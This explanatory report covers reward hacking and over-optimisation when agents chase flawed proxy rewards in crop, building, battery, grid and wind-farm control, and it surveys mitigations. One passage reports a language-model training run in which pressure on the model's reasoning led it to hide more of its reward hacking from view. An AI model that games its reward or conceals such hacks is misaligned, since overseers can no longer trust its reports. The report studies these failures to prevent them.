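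In the experiment on objectives, the researchers trained some models on maize yield alone and others on a mixture of yield, profit and careful water use. They then tested all the models on those three objectives and on careful nutrient use, which none had trained on. On the scale below, 0 is the score for doing nothing and 1 is the score of a scripted schedule based on agronomic advice. The trained models' scores are averages of three runs, and scores can be compared only within a row.

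| Objective in the test | Untrained, with reasoning | Yield only, with reasoning | Mixture, with reasoning | Yield only, no reasoning | Mixture, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Profit | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Water | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Nutrients | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

With reasoning, the models trained on yield alone beat the untrained model on all four objectives in every run. Training on the mixture gave slightly better results on three of them. Reasoning was not necessary for this transfer, because the yield-only models also did well without it.

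Reasoning made more difference where inputs carried a cost or the objectives varied. In a separate experiment on potatoes with a profit reward, models with reasoning earned the equivalent of 7 to 11 tonnes per hectare, depending on the weather. Models without it earned about 0.1, the same as doing nothing. In training, the model makes four attempts at each season and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it can't learn once all four attempts do nothing. The three potato runs without reasoning stopped after 14, 17 and 27 of the 200 planned steps.

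Gui and colleagues suggest that reasoning keeps the attempts varied, but they have not isolated the cause. With a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, the version without reasoning did better on most of the WOFOST tasks, though the researchers trained each version only once. The reasoning also isn't always sound. In a published example, the model described 27 kilograms of potato per hectare as "high", although according to the prompt successful crops produce thousands.

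The experiment provides little evidence about misspecification, because the prompt gave each objective as the same formula used to compute the score. No model had to infer anything the designer wanted but left unstated. The results therefore give no reason to expect a model to protect the groundwater if its prompt asks for profit and omits leaching.

The objectives also largely agree with one another. The water score is

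y − 0.1(W/500) − 4·max(0, 0.8 − y)² − 2·max(0, W/500 − 1)²

where y is the harvest as a share of a reference yield and W is irrigation in millimetres. Using 500 millimetres of water lowers the score by only 0.1, whereas a harvest at 5% of the reference lowers it by 2.25 through the yield penalty alone. The profit formula deducts 0.05 kilograms of grain per millimetre of water, about 140 times less than Tao and colleagues' profit reward. A model could ignore the stated objective, pursue yield and still score well on both. A more telling test would use objectives that require different actions, and check whether the model changes its doses when the prompt changes.

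Even when the objective is stated, a model also needs information about the field and experience of it. When Gui and colleagues removed soil nutrients and moisture from the prompt, the average score with reasoning fell from 5.4 to 0.9, below the untrained model's 1.4. In four of six cases, a model trained in one simulator and tested in another did worse than an untrained one. A model trained on several combinations of simulator, actions and objective did better on a new combination in DSSAT, achieving about 86% of the gain of a model trained for that task. But on new profit tasks in WOFOST and Cycles, its average was slightly below the untrained model's.

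### Whether a learned reward is another proxy

An agent trained on a learned reward still maximises a number that can differ from the true objective. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently small average error guarantees a good policy, but that a reward with a low error on the data it was learned from can still produce a very bad policy. This happens mainly because training takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data. If residents compare only seasons with doses below 200 kilograms, the learned reward may be badly wrong at 400, and a stronger search for high reward is more likely to find such an error.

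*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which it is better to keep preferences out of training. On a farm, a model would predict the yield and leaching for each dose, and people would apply their own values to the predictions. This makes it easy to change the objective later. Gans adds that training the model on preferences can work better when people find the predictions too hard to use well.

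A written reward can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so the objection doesn't by itself favour formulas. A learned reward is easier to correct in one respect, because the designers can show people seasons produced by the new policy, collect new comparisons and train again. The agent can also keep several plausible rewards, as in inverse reward design, and act cautiously or ask people where the rewards differ. But more questions don't help if the comparisons leave out something important. If people see only grain and leaching, for example, the agent can't learn from their answers what they think of nitrous oxide.

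## Whether stronger optimisation makes a flawed reward worse

Researchers disagree about whether a flawed reward does more harm as agents improve. Some expect a better optimiser to widen the gap between the proxy and the true objective, because it searches more thoroughly for ways to raise the proxy. Others think most bad policies in applied work come from too little training or poor settings, so a better optimiser would usually help.

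The example of an agent that maximises yield in the invented field is consistent with either view. The true objective used earlier charges for both fertiliser and leaching. Under it, the return rises from 6,000 with no nitrogen to 8,042 at 117 kilograms, then falls to 7,000 at 200, where yield peaks. More optimisation therefore helps an agent that applies 60 kilograms and harms one that applies 120. The dispute is largely about where real agents fall on this curve and whether their designers can tell.

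### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues ran the founding experiment in four simulators: self-driving cars in highway traffic, social-distancing rules in an epidemic, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on a separate true reward. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

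Agents with larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine rewards they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward dropped suddenly because the agent switched to a different strategy beyond a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

In one of these cases, an agent controls the self-driving cars where a ramp joins a highway, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short journeys but reward average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp, which raises the average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 and the average rises to 23.75,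 but the passengers on the ramp never arrive. Tests with only small networks would not have revealed this behaviour.

Some stronger agents lowered the true reward without raising the proxy reward. When the cars could adjust their speed more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infection had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic. The harm does not seem to have been necessary for a high proxy reward, so a small extra penalty might have prevented it.

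How bad the results are also depends on which true reward the researchers chose. In the diabetes case, the proxy was the risk of dangerously low blood sugar and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Agents with larger networks protected the patient better but used more insulin. At the study's prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. These agents therefore did worse on the true reward, though a patient with good insurance would probably prefer them.

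Larger networks did no harm under the other four rewards. One Riverraid reward favoured surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. But under a Riverraid reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so testing larger networks alone can miss harm that appears with longer training.

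Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector they report did barely better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall with geometry. An example with two yes-or-no decisions illustrates their explanation. Suppose a farmer can apply a spring dose, a late dose, both or neither. The spring dose adds 400 kilograms of grain and the late dose adds 100. However, most of the late dose leaches, and people consider that damage as bad as losing 300 kilograms of grain, so the late dose has a true value of −200.

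A policy is then a pair of probabilities, one for each dose, and we can draw it as a point in a square. The directions in which yield and the true return rise fastest are 41 degrees apart. Training starts in the middle of the square and follows the yield direction, so the probability of the spring dose grows four times as quickly as that of the late dose. Once the spring dose is certain, the point has reached an edge of the square, and training can raise yield only by making the late dose more likely.

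| Stage of training | Chance of spring dose | Chance of late dose | Added yield (kg) | True value (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 250 | 100 |
| At the edge | 100% | 63% | 463 | 275 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 500 | 200 |

Before the edge, the gain from the spring dose outweighs the harm from the late one. After it, only the harm is left.

With more states and actions, the square becomes a solid with many faces, and each coordinate measures how often the policy takes a given action in a given state. Each time training reaches another face, it must change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is small.

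The fall in true return is common but far from universal. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on small artificial problems, such as grids and trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

### When to stop training

Each turn also reduces how much proxy reward the agent gains for a given change in its policy, and Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. The designer chooses an angle θ, the largest that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true objective. Training stops once

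gain in proxy return / change in policy < sin(θ) × G

where G is the gain per unit of change when nothing blocks the path. Below this threshold, at least one objective within the angle θ would lose from further training.

In the example, G is 412 kilograms per unit of distance across the square, and the gain along the edge is 100. With θ at 41 degrees, the threshold is about 268, so training stops at the edge and the true value stays at 275. If the designer had assumed an angle of at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 72 and training would continue to the end.

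The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but using it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss occurs because the rule stops training early enough to prevent a fall under any objective within the angle, even though more training would have increased the reward under most of them. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

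The rule's main difficulty is that someone has to know θ in advance. If the true angle is larger than assumed, the policy can be as bad as one trained without the rule. For a fertiliser agent, the angle depends on the value assigned to leaching damage, which designers disagree about. If people value the damage from the late dose at 30 kilograms of grain instead of 300, the angle in the example shrinks from 41 degrees to 4. A designer who can't choose between these angles has to assume 41 degrees, and loses 26 kilograms of true value if the angle is actually 4. Asking experts to judge a few complete seasons could help to estimate the angle.

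### Staying close to local practice

Designers can also let training run to the end but penalise the agent for departing from a policy they trust. For a fertiliser agent, that could be what local farmers already do. *Correlated Proxies* starts from the observation that people choose a proxy because it follows the true objective under ordinary behaviour. It measures this by the correlation r between the two rewards, over the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the trusted policy had. To prevent this, the agent maximises

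J(π) − λ√χ²

Here J(π) is the proxy return, and χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits situations and takes actions that are rare under the trusted one. The weight λ is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy, so a perfect proxy (r = 1) needs no penalty. The true return provably improves if r is positive, the new policy does only things the trusted policy sometimes does, and the gain in proxy return exceeds the penalty.

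The researchers tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' simulators, a language model, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives median true rewards. Higher values are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
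| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in every task, although the gain was small in the epidemic task. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each task. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that designers can't do this when the true reward is unknown.

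The penalty compares the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because small differences in action can accumulate. In the diabetes task, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. A fertiliser agent that adds 5 kilograms to local practice every week would differ little from that practice in any one week, but would apply an extra 100 kilograms over 20 weeks.

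A penalty for departing from local practice would rule out some of the worst crop policies. No farmer applies 19,920 kilograms of nitrogen, as Tao and colleagues' agent trained with free nitrogen did, or fertilises wheat the week before harvest, as Baja and colleagues' early agents did. But the penalty would also discourage unfamiliar methods that work well, such as frequent small doses of fertiliser.

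A more serious problem arises if local practice already exceeds the dose that maximises the true return. If farmers in the invented field apply between 60 and 100 kilograms, yield and the true return rise together, so an agent that stays within that range applies 100 and has a true return of 8,000, compared with 7,840 at the middle dose. If farmers instead apply between 140 and 180, as insurance against a shortage, yield and the true return are negatively correlated and the guarantee no longer applies. An agent that stays within this range applies 180 and has a true return of 7,440, which is below the 7,760 at the middle dose but still above the 7,000 of an unrestrained yield agent. Before using local practice as the anchor, a designer should check that yield and the true return rise together within it.

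Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst reward that still has an assumed correlation, r, with the proxy. They found that agents trained with the earlier penalty still reached situations the trusted policy never did, partly because the network that estimates the difference between the policies had not been trained enough. Training that network more thoroughly helped, and their method gave better worst-case results than the earlier penalty. The method still requires a choice of r, and they know of no principled way to make it.

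Another version of their method treats the true reward as a weighted sum of known quantities and reports the weights under which the policy would do worst. If those weights were high on leaching for a fertiliser agent, the designer would know to check leaching. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on quantities left out of the sum.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

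Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes trusting the reward less where it is uncertain. The agent keeps several separate estimates of each action's value and chooses the action with the highest

V / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where V is the average estimate, σₘ the disagreement among the estimates and σₕ the disagreement among people who rate the action. The other symbols are weights.

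Suppose a fertiliser agent learns its estimates from records of local practice, where 100 kilograms is a common dose and nobody applies 300. It estimates a yield of 9,000 kilograms for the 100-kilogram dose, with a disagreement of 100, and 9,900 kilograms for the 300-kilogram dose, with a disagreement of 2,000. If λα is 0.0001 and there are no human ratings, the scores are 8,911 and 8,250 respectively, so the agent chooses the 100-kilogram dose.

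Singha tested the method on a grid with traps that pay the agent for visiting them, though the real task is to reach a goal. Over the last 100 episodes, the agent visited traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 times under a standard algorithm. Its average reward was 1.2, compared with 166. Singha regards the lower reward as intended, since most of the reward had come from traps. But reaching the goal pays 10 points, so an average of 1.2 leaves some doubt about how often the agent completed the task.

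The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where the estimates disagree most, but this assumption can fail when all the estimates omit the same thing. For example, they may all agree that 200 kilograms gives the highest yield, while none of them includes leaching. Human ratings help only if the raters know about the leaching and care about it. In Singha's grid experiments, the raters were simulated.

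The formula also goes wrong when values are negative, as profits can be. A loss of 300 euros with no disagreement scores −300. A loss of 500 euros with enough disagreement to double the divisor scores −250, so the agent chooses the larger and less certain loss.

### Rare but enormous errors

Developers of language models commonly penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a trusted model instead of χ². For a single decision, with p the new policy's probability of an action and q the trusted policy's, it is the sum over all actions of

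p × log(p/q)

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the trusted policy, but do no better than it on the true objective.

Suppose, for example, that a crop simulator has a bug that makes it report a yield of 10 million kilograms for one odd combination of doses, and that local practice produces this combination once in a million seasons. An agent that produces it once in a thousand seasons roughly doubles its average reported yield, yet its KL divergence from local practice is only about 0.006. For comparison, always choosing a dose that farmers use in half of all seasons gives a divergence of 0.69.

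The χ² penalty does better here. At the strength *Correlated Proxies* recommends, it roughly cancels the false gain, because the very large error also raises σ. But a designer who estimated σ from a few thousand seasons of local practice would probably never see the error, and so would set the penalty far too low. A simpler fix is to cap the reward at the highest yield the crop could plausibly reach, since a bounded reward rules out such errors.

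Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true objective, relaxing the KL penalty lets the true objective grow without limit. Two language reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. Independence is harder for a fertiliser reward to satisfy, because the dose that raises yield also raises leaching.

### Over-optimisation in language models

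Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in language models. They trained a reward model to imitate a "gold standard" reward, then optimised against the imitation. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise the results, performance on the gold standard first improved and then declined. The decline was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data, so a better reward can offset some of the effect of stronger optimisation.

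Extra pressure can also hide the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

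In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's output mentioned reward hacking about as often as before. The run with the pressure was small and did not contribute to any production model, but it fits the pattern of over-optimisation because the reasoning looked cleaner while the behaviour got worse.

Other evidence from language models suggests that more capable models need not exploit their rewards more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But developers change the rewards and safeguards from one model to the next, so comparing successive models can't isolate the effect of a stronger optimiser.

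### Crop agents that optimise too little

Many crop agents perform poorly even on the reward they were trained on. *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management* (Balderas, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared two standard training algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and DQN (deep Q-network), on simulated Florida maize. The fertiliser reward was nitrogen uptake minus half the nitrogen applied, and the irrigation reward was plant growth minus a penalty for water use. The combined task used Tao and colleagues' profit reward. Each figure is an average over 1,000 seasons with random weather.

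| Task | No inputs | Expert schedule | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | 42.5 | 55.2 | 57.0 | 21.2 |
| Irrigation | 8,214 | 12,068 | 12,390 | 10,765 |
| Both | 176 | 692 | 257 | 595 |

On the fertiliser task, the DQN agent scored half as much as a policy that applied no fertiliser. On the combined task, the PPO agent never irrigated, while the expert schedule and the DQN agent both did and scored more than twice as much under the same reward. Balderas and colleagues suspect poorly chosen settings, since they had tuned neither algorithm. A designer who saw only the PPO policy might have wrongly concluded that the reward made water too expensive.

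Other crop studies have similar faults. For example, Tao and colleagues trained one agent with a leaching penalty and another for profit, and the profit agent's policy scored higher on the leaching-penalty reward than the policy trained on it. In these cases, a stronger optimiser would at least have produced the policy that scores highest on the reward.

In one study, better optimisation improved results that the reward did not measure. Baja and colleagues' optimiser, which was given the season's weather in advance, beat their trained agent on profit and nitrogen losses as well as on the nitrogen-efficiency reward. This supports the view that bad policies are undertrained, but only to a degree, because training cannot give an agent perfect knowledge of the weather.

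The same study also suggests that stronger optimisation can make a flawed reward worse, since an agent has to be fairly capable to discover that fertilising just before harvest raises the reward. Restricting the agent's actions stopped this, and similar limits in other crop studies, such as a short list of permitted doses, may partly explain why so few of them report over-optimisation.

The crop evidence therefore shows that poor training is common, not that better training is safe. Balderas and colleagues scored their agents only on the training rewards, so nobody knows whether the PPO agent that did best on fertiliser also caused the least leaching. An agent that still scores poorly on its own reward may not have reached the point where the true return begins to fall.

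### An experiment that could settle the question for crops

Tao and colleagues varied the reward but trained only one policy per reward. Balderas and colleagues varied the algorithm but not the measure of success. Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability and scored them on a separate objective, but did not study crop management. A crop version of their experiment would train agents at several levels of capability on one flawed reward and score them on a fuller objective.

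Researchers could train agents on a flawed reward, such as yield minus too small a penalty for nitrogen, and vary the size of the network, the number of training seasons, the precision of the doses and the number of soil and weather variables the agent observes. They would need perhaps ten training runs at each level, because differences between runs are often as large as the effects being measured. They should also confirm that each stronger agent earns more of the flawed reward in weather it hasn't seen, since a larger network may train badly and optimise no better than a smaller one.

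The fuller score should include profit, leaching through the following winter, nitrous oxide emissions and the nitrogen left in the soil after several years. A multi-year simulator such as Cycles would suit this best. Because people disagree about prices, the researchers should publish each quantity separately and repeat the ranking under a range of prices.

If stronger optimisation is the danger, the fuller score should peak at an intermediate level of capability and then fall while the flawed reward keeps rising. If poor training is the main problem, the fuller score should rise with capability and then level off. A second set of agents, trained with the full charge for nitrogen damage, would serve as a control. If those agents improve steadily while the others decline, the decline is caused by the flawed reward rather than by a side effect of larger networks or longer training.

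## Whether narrow rewards do comparable harm in energy systems and fisheries

A narrow reward could be unusually harmful in nitrogen management because fertiliser is cheap compared with the grain it can add, nobody sees nitrate leave the field, and the damage reaches other people months or years later. If these features explain the crop results, agents should do less harm where people quickly notice mistakes, as they do when a house is cold. But similar damage should appear wherever a reward leaves something out if the omission is enough to cause it.

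Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. The main exceptions are the data-centre and commercial cooling systems described earlier and a heating trial in an occupied house.

### Cold houses and wasted heat

A heating agent's reward usually subtracts both energy use and discomfort. In *SINERGYM* (2024), a simulated testbed for building control, the default reward has the form

r = −ω × λ_P × P − (1 − ω) × λ_T × D

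P is electrical power and D is the number of degrees by which a room is outside its comfort range. The weight ω sets the relative importance of the two, and the λ terms convert watts and degrees to a common scale. The balance also depends on that scaling, because doubling λ_T doubles the penalty for each degree. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) sets ω to 0.5 in most of its experiments and describes this as a complete balance, which is true only if the scaling is right.

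Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested twelve weights on discomfort in BOPTEST, a set of detailed building simulations. The simulated house is in Brussels and has 192 square metres of floor, a heat pump and no cooling. Discomfort is measured in degree-hours, so a room that is two degrees too cold for three hours counts as six. Converted to electricity for the whole house, the weights set a penalty of between 0.08 and 8 kilowatt-hours per degree-hour. They also trained agents with a penalty of 400 kilowatt-hours per degree-hour, and others under a firm comfort limit. The table gives averages over two-week tests for one of their algorithms.

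| Policy | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No heating, the best policy at the lowest charges | 0 | 2,390 |
| Charge of 8 kWh per degree-hour | 2.11 | 13 |
| Charge of 400 kWh per degree-hour | 3.10 | 4 |
| Firm comfort limit | 2.81 | 7 |
| Ordinary controller | 2.50 | 59 |

Without heating, the house is on average about 7 degrees outside its comfort range, yet doing nothing is the best policy for this reward. Some crop agents also learned to do nothing, but they had missed better policies.

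When the charge is very high, the agent wastes energy. Raising it from 8 to 400 uses another 190 kilowatt-hours in two weeks and prevents only 9 degree-hours of discomfort, or about 20 kilowatt-hours per degree-hour. At low charges, preventing a degree-hour takes less than 0.6 kilowatt-hours.

Between these extremes, the choice of weight matters much less. Raising the weight from 1.5 to 8 reduces discomfort by a factor of about seven and increases the agents' energy use by only 5 to 9%. At 8, the agent in the table causes less discomfort and uses less energy than the ordinary controller, partly because it receives forecasts of when the family will want the house warm.

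The designers still had to choose a weight, even with a firm limit. Training periods could begin with the house already outside the comfort range, so no policy could comply fully. In every run, the multiplier rose to the maximum the designers had set, and that maximum determined the policy.

### A month in an occupied house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learning agent for a winter month in a 1920s house in Indiana. Earlier published trials in homes totaled only 43 days. The reward subtracted the cost of electricity, a charge for peak demand, and a penalty for departing from the residents' preferred temperature.

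The agent cut heating energy by 20.9% relative to normal thermostat operation, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 38.4%. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, at an average of 18.3 degrees, compared with 19.9 under normal operation and 19.5 in the residents' own schedule. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the saving was 8.0%. The percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD), calculated with a standard formula, rose from 7.3% to 13.5%, above the 10% that practitioners usually accept. The residents reported discomfort three times.

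The discomfort weight does not seem to explain the agent's behaviour in very cold weather, although Mulayim and colleagues attribute it to that weight. The reward deducted 3 dollars for each degree-hour of discomfort, the price of 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Judging from the house's normal energy use, keeping it one degree warmer takes about 5 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.2 an hour. The reward therefore strongly favoured a warmer house, but the agent had not learned to provide one. Most of its parameters were still changing when the trial ended, and the thermostat used a different temperature sensor from the agent. A stronger optimiser would probably have made the residents more comfortable.

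Two of the three complaints came from a flaw in the objective itself. The house was at 18 degrees both times, the residents' stated preference at the time, so even an agent that followed the schedule perfectly would have left them cold.

### Gaps in comfort formulas

The reward in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) penalizes discomfort only when people are present and the predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD) exceeds 20%. The penalty then counts every point of PPD, so it jumps from zero at 20% to the full 21 points at 21%. An agent trained to save energy should therefore keep PPD just below 20%, twice the usual limit of 10%. This prediction follows from the formula, and how closely trained agents approach the threshold remains to be measured.

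Other reward formulas leave out part of what makes a room comfortable. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) penalises temperatures outside 20 to 26 degrees but ignores humidity and air movement, because its testbed lacks the sensor data to include them. A reward may also omit air quality, which would let an agent save heat by bringing in less fresh air. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes a design that enforces the ventilation requirement outside the agent, so the learned policy cannot override it.

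### Batteries that trade too often

A grid battery can earn money through arbitrage, charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, but each cycle wears the battery out a little. *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) uses expected trading profit as its objective and explicitly excludes the costs of wear.

In *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization*, Nnorom, Ogut and colleagues (2025) calculated how much this omission matters. They used a planning algorithm rather than a learning agent, but the objective raises the same problem. In their model, a battery that completes two full cycles a day loses a tenth of its capacity in 5.6 years. At four cycles a day, the same loss takes 2.75 years. Both batteries complete about 4,000 cycles before reaching that point, so a cycle today uses up one that the owner could have sold later.

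Suppose a battery lasts 4,000 cycles and can earn 100 dollars from the first cycle each day and 20 from the second. If it runs both, it earns 120 dollars a day for five and a half years, or 240,000 dollars. If it runs only the first, it earns 400,000 dollars over eleven years. An agent rewarded for each day's profit runs both. Subtracting any wear charge between 20 and 100 dollars per cycle from the reward makes the agent skip the second.

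The right charge also depends on how much the owner values early income. At an interest rate of 20%, the advantage of one cycle a day in this example shrinks from 67% to 14%. It shrinks further if the battery also ages while idle.

Nnorom and colleagues found the same trade-off with hourly Texas prices from 2012. As they raised the charge for ageing, the battery's life increased from about 6 years to 22. Average hourly revenue fell, but revenue over the battery's life rose. At 20% interest, the battery lasted about ten years under the most valuable plan. Under a plan that made it last almost nine years, the battery sat idle for most of the winter and ran almost daily in summer, when prices varied more.

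Wear looks less expensive in *Optimal Battery Charge Scheduling For Revenue Stacking Under Operational Constraints* (2023), which simulated arbitrage on the German day-ahead market and found that declining capacity and efficiency changed profit by 6.67% over the whole run. This figure appears to include the sales lost to a weaker battery, but not the cost of replacing the battery sooner.

Designers can include battery wear in the reward in several ways. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, penalizes the agent for lost battery health based on the replacement cost. That cost is easy to look up, but the owner actually loses the future income that the used-up capacity would have earned. If price differences are shrinking, that income may be much less than the replacement cost.

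Holtorf and Shin (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, estimate a battery's future income directly, working backwards from the end of its life to calculate what it is worth at each level of health and charge. The controller then accepts a trade only if it pays more than the battery value it uses up. In tests on past market data, this controller earned at least 10% more than the alternatives.

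An agent trained over a battery's whole life could, in principle, learn the same thing from profit alone. Holtorf and Shin explain that this is hard in practice because trades pay within minutes or hours while wear costs appear over years, so training would need very long simulations with very short time steps. The stakes are high because income is uneven. They cite industry figures for Texas and Australia in which two-hour batteries earned nearly half their revenue on the best 10% of days.

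Even a reward designed to limit wear can omit some of its causes. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to divide the work of stabilising the grid among several batteries. Its proxy reward reduced deep cycles and the wear they cause, but left out temperature and the ageing of batteries at rest. An agent could therefore avoid deep cycles while letting a battery age faster in other ways.

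### Many agents and one cheap hour

In demand response, homes shift their electricity use away from expensive hours. One agent that does this helps the grid, but many agents with the same reward can create a new problem.

Suppose 100 homes each need to run a 3-kilowatt water heater for one hour. Without agents, the heaters spread evenly over six evening hours and add 50 kilowatts to each. Other demand peaks at 200 kilowatts in the evening, so the total peak is 250. The power company then makes electricity cheapest at 2 a.m., when other demand is only 50 kilowatts. To minimise its own bill, every agent chooses that hour, so demand reaches 350 kilowatts. If the heaters instead spread evenly over four night hours, night demand would be only 125 kilowatts, and the evening peak would fall to 200.

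No agent has a reason to move to 3 a.m., because its own bill would rise. Raising the 2 a.m. price the next day may send all the agents to 3 a.m. together. The reward needs a term for the neighbourhood's total demand, or the agents need different prices or limits.

*CityLearn* (2020) simulates this kind of problem. Users write the reward and can train either one agent for all the buildings or one for each. The simulator overrides any action that would leave a building short of heating or cooling, so agents cannot save money by withholding either, but how total demand varies over time still depends on the reward.

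*A Centralised Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2020) describes a competition based on CityLearn that scored the district as a whole. The score was the average of five measures: the highest peak of the year, the average daily peak, how sharply demand changed, how uneven it was, and total consumption. Each was relative to a simple rule-based controller, so a score below 1 counted as an improvement. A policy could therefore raise the yearly peak by 20%, which would be worse for a transformer that overloads at that peak, and still score 0.992 by improving the other four measures by 6% each.

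There is no known case of learning agents causing a new demand peak on a real grid. This would require many agents responding to the same signal, and few places have them yet.

### Wind turbines and their neighbours

A wind turbine slows the air behind it, so turbines further back produce less power. In wake steering, the front turbine turns slightly away from the wind and pushes its wake aside. It loses some power, but the farm as a whole can produce more.

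Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to steer three simulated turbines in a row. When the agents were rewarded only for power, the farm produced more than under ordinary control. Fatigue loads on the blades fell at the front turbine but generally rose at the one behind it. The researchers plot these changes over time but give no single figure for the increase.

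They then penalised any increase in the highest load beyond 10, 20 or 30%. In testing, the agents with the two looser limits acted to stay within them and produced less power than the agents without a limit. The agents with the 10% limit exceeded it at times and produced more power than those with the 20% limit. This test used one set of agents per limit and 50 minutes of simulated wind, so it gives little evidence of how often violations would occur.

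The limit can also miss large load increases on individual turbines, because it compares only the highest turbine load under the agents with the highest under ordinary control. If the three loads are normally 100, 60 and 60, a 10% limit allows all three to reach 110, an 83% increase for the second and third turbines.

The load is also hard to measure. Åstrand and colleagues estimate it with a neural network that averages the wind over ten minutes, so the estimate can miss the effect of rapid turning. *WFCRL* (2025), a benchmark for wind-farm agents, adds a load penalty to its power reward, but one of its two simulators does not calculate loads. For that simulator, the penalty uses an estimate based on local turbulence and wind speed, and an agent could learn to lower that estimate without reducing the real strain.

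Wind farm noise harms people outside the farm. *Noise Steering* (2026) rewards power but penalizes breaking a noise limit and making large changes in the turbines' direction and power. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) moved from simulation to a wind tunnel, with power as its goal. It acknowledges that real operators must also consider loads and component lifetime. These studies show that the risk is plausible, but none measures damage at a working wind farm.

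### Rewards for catching fish

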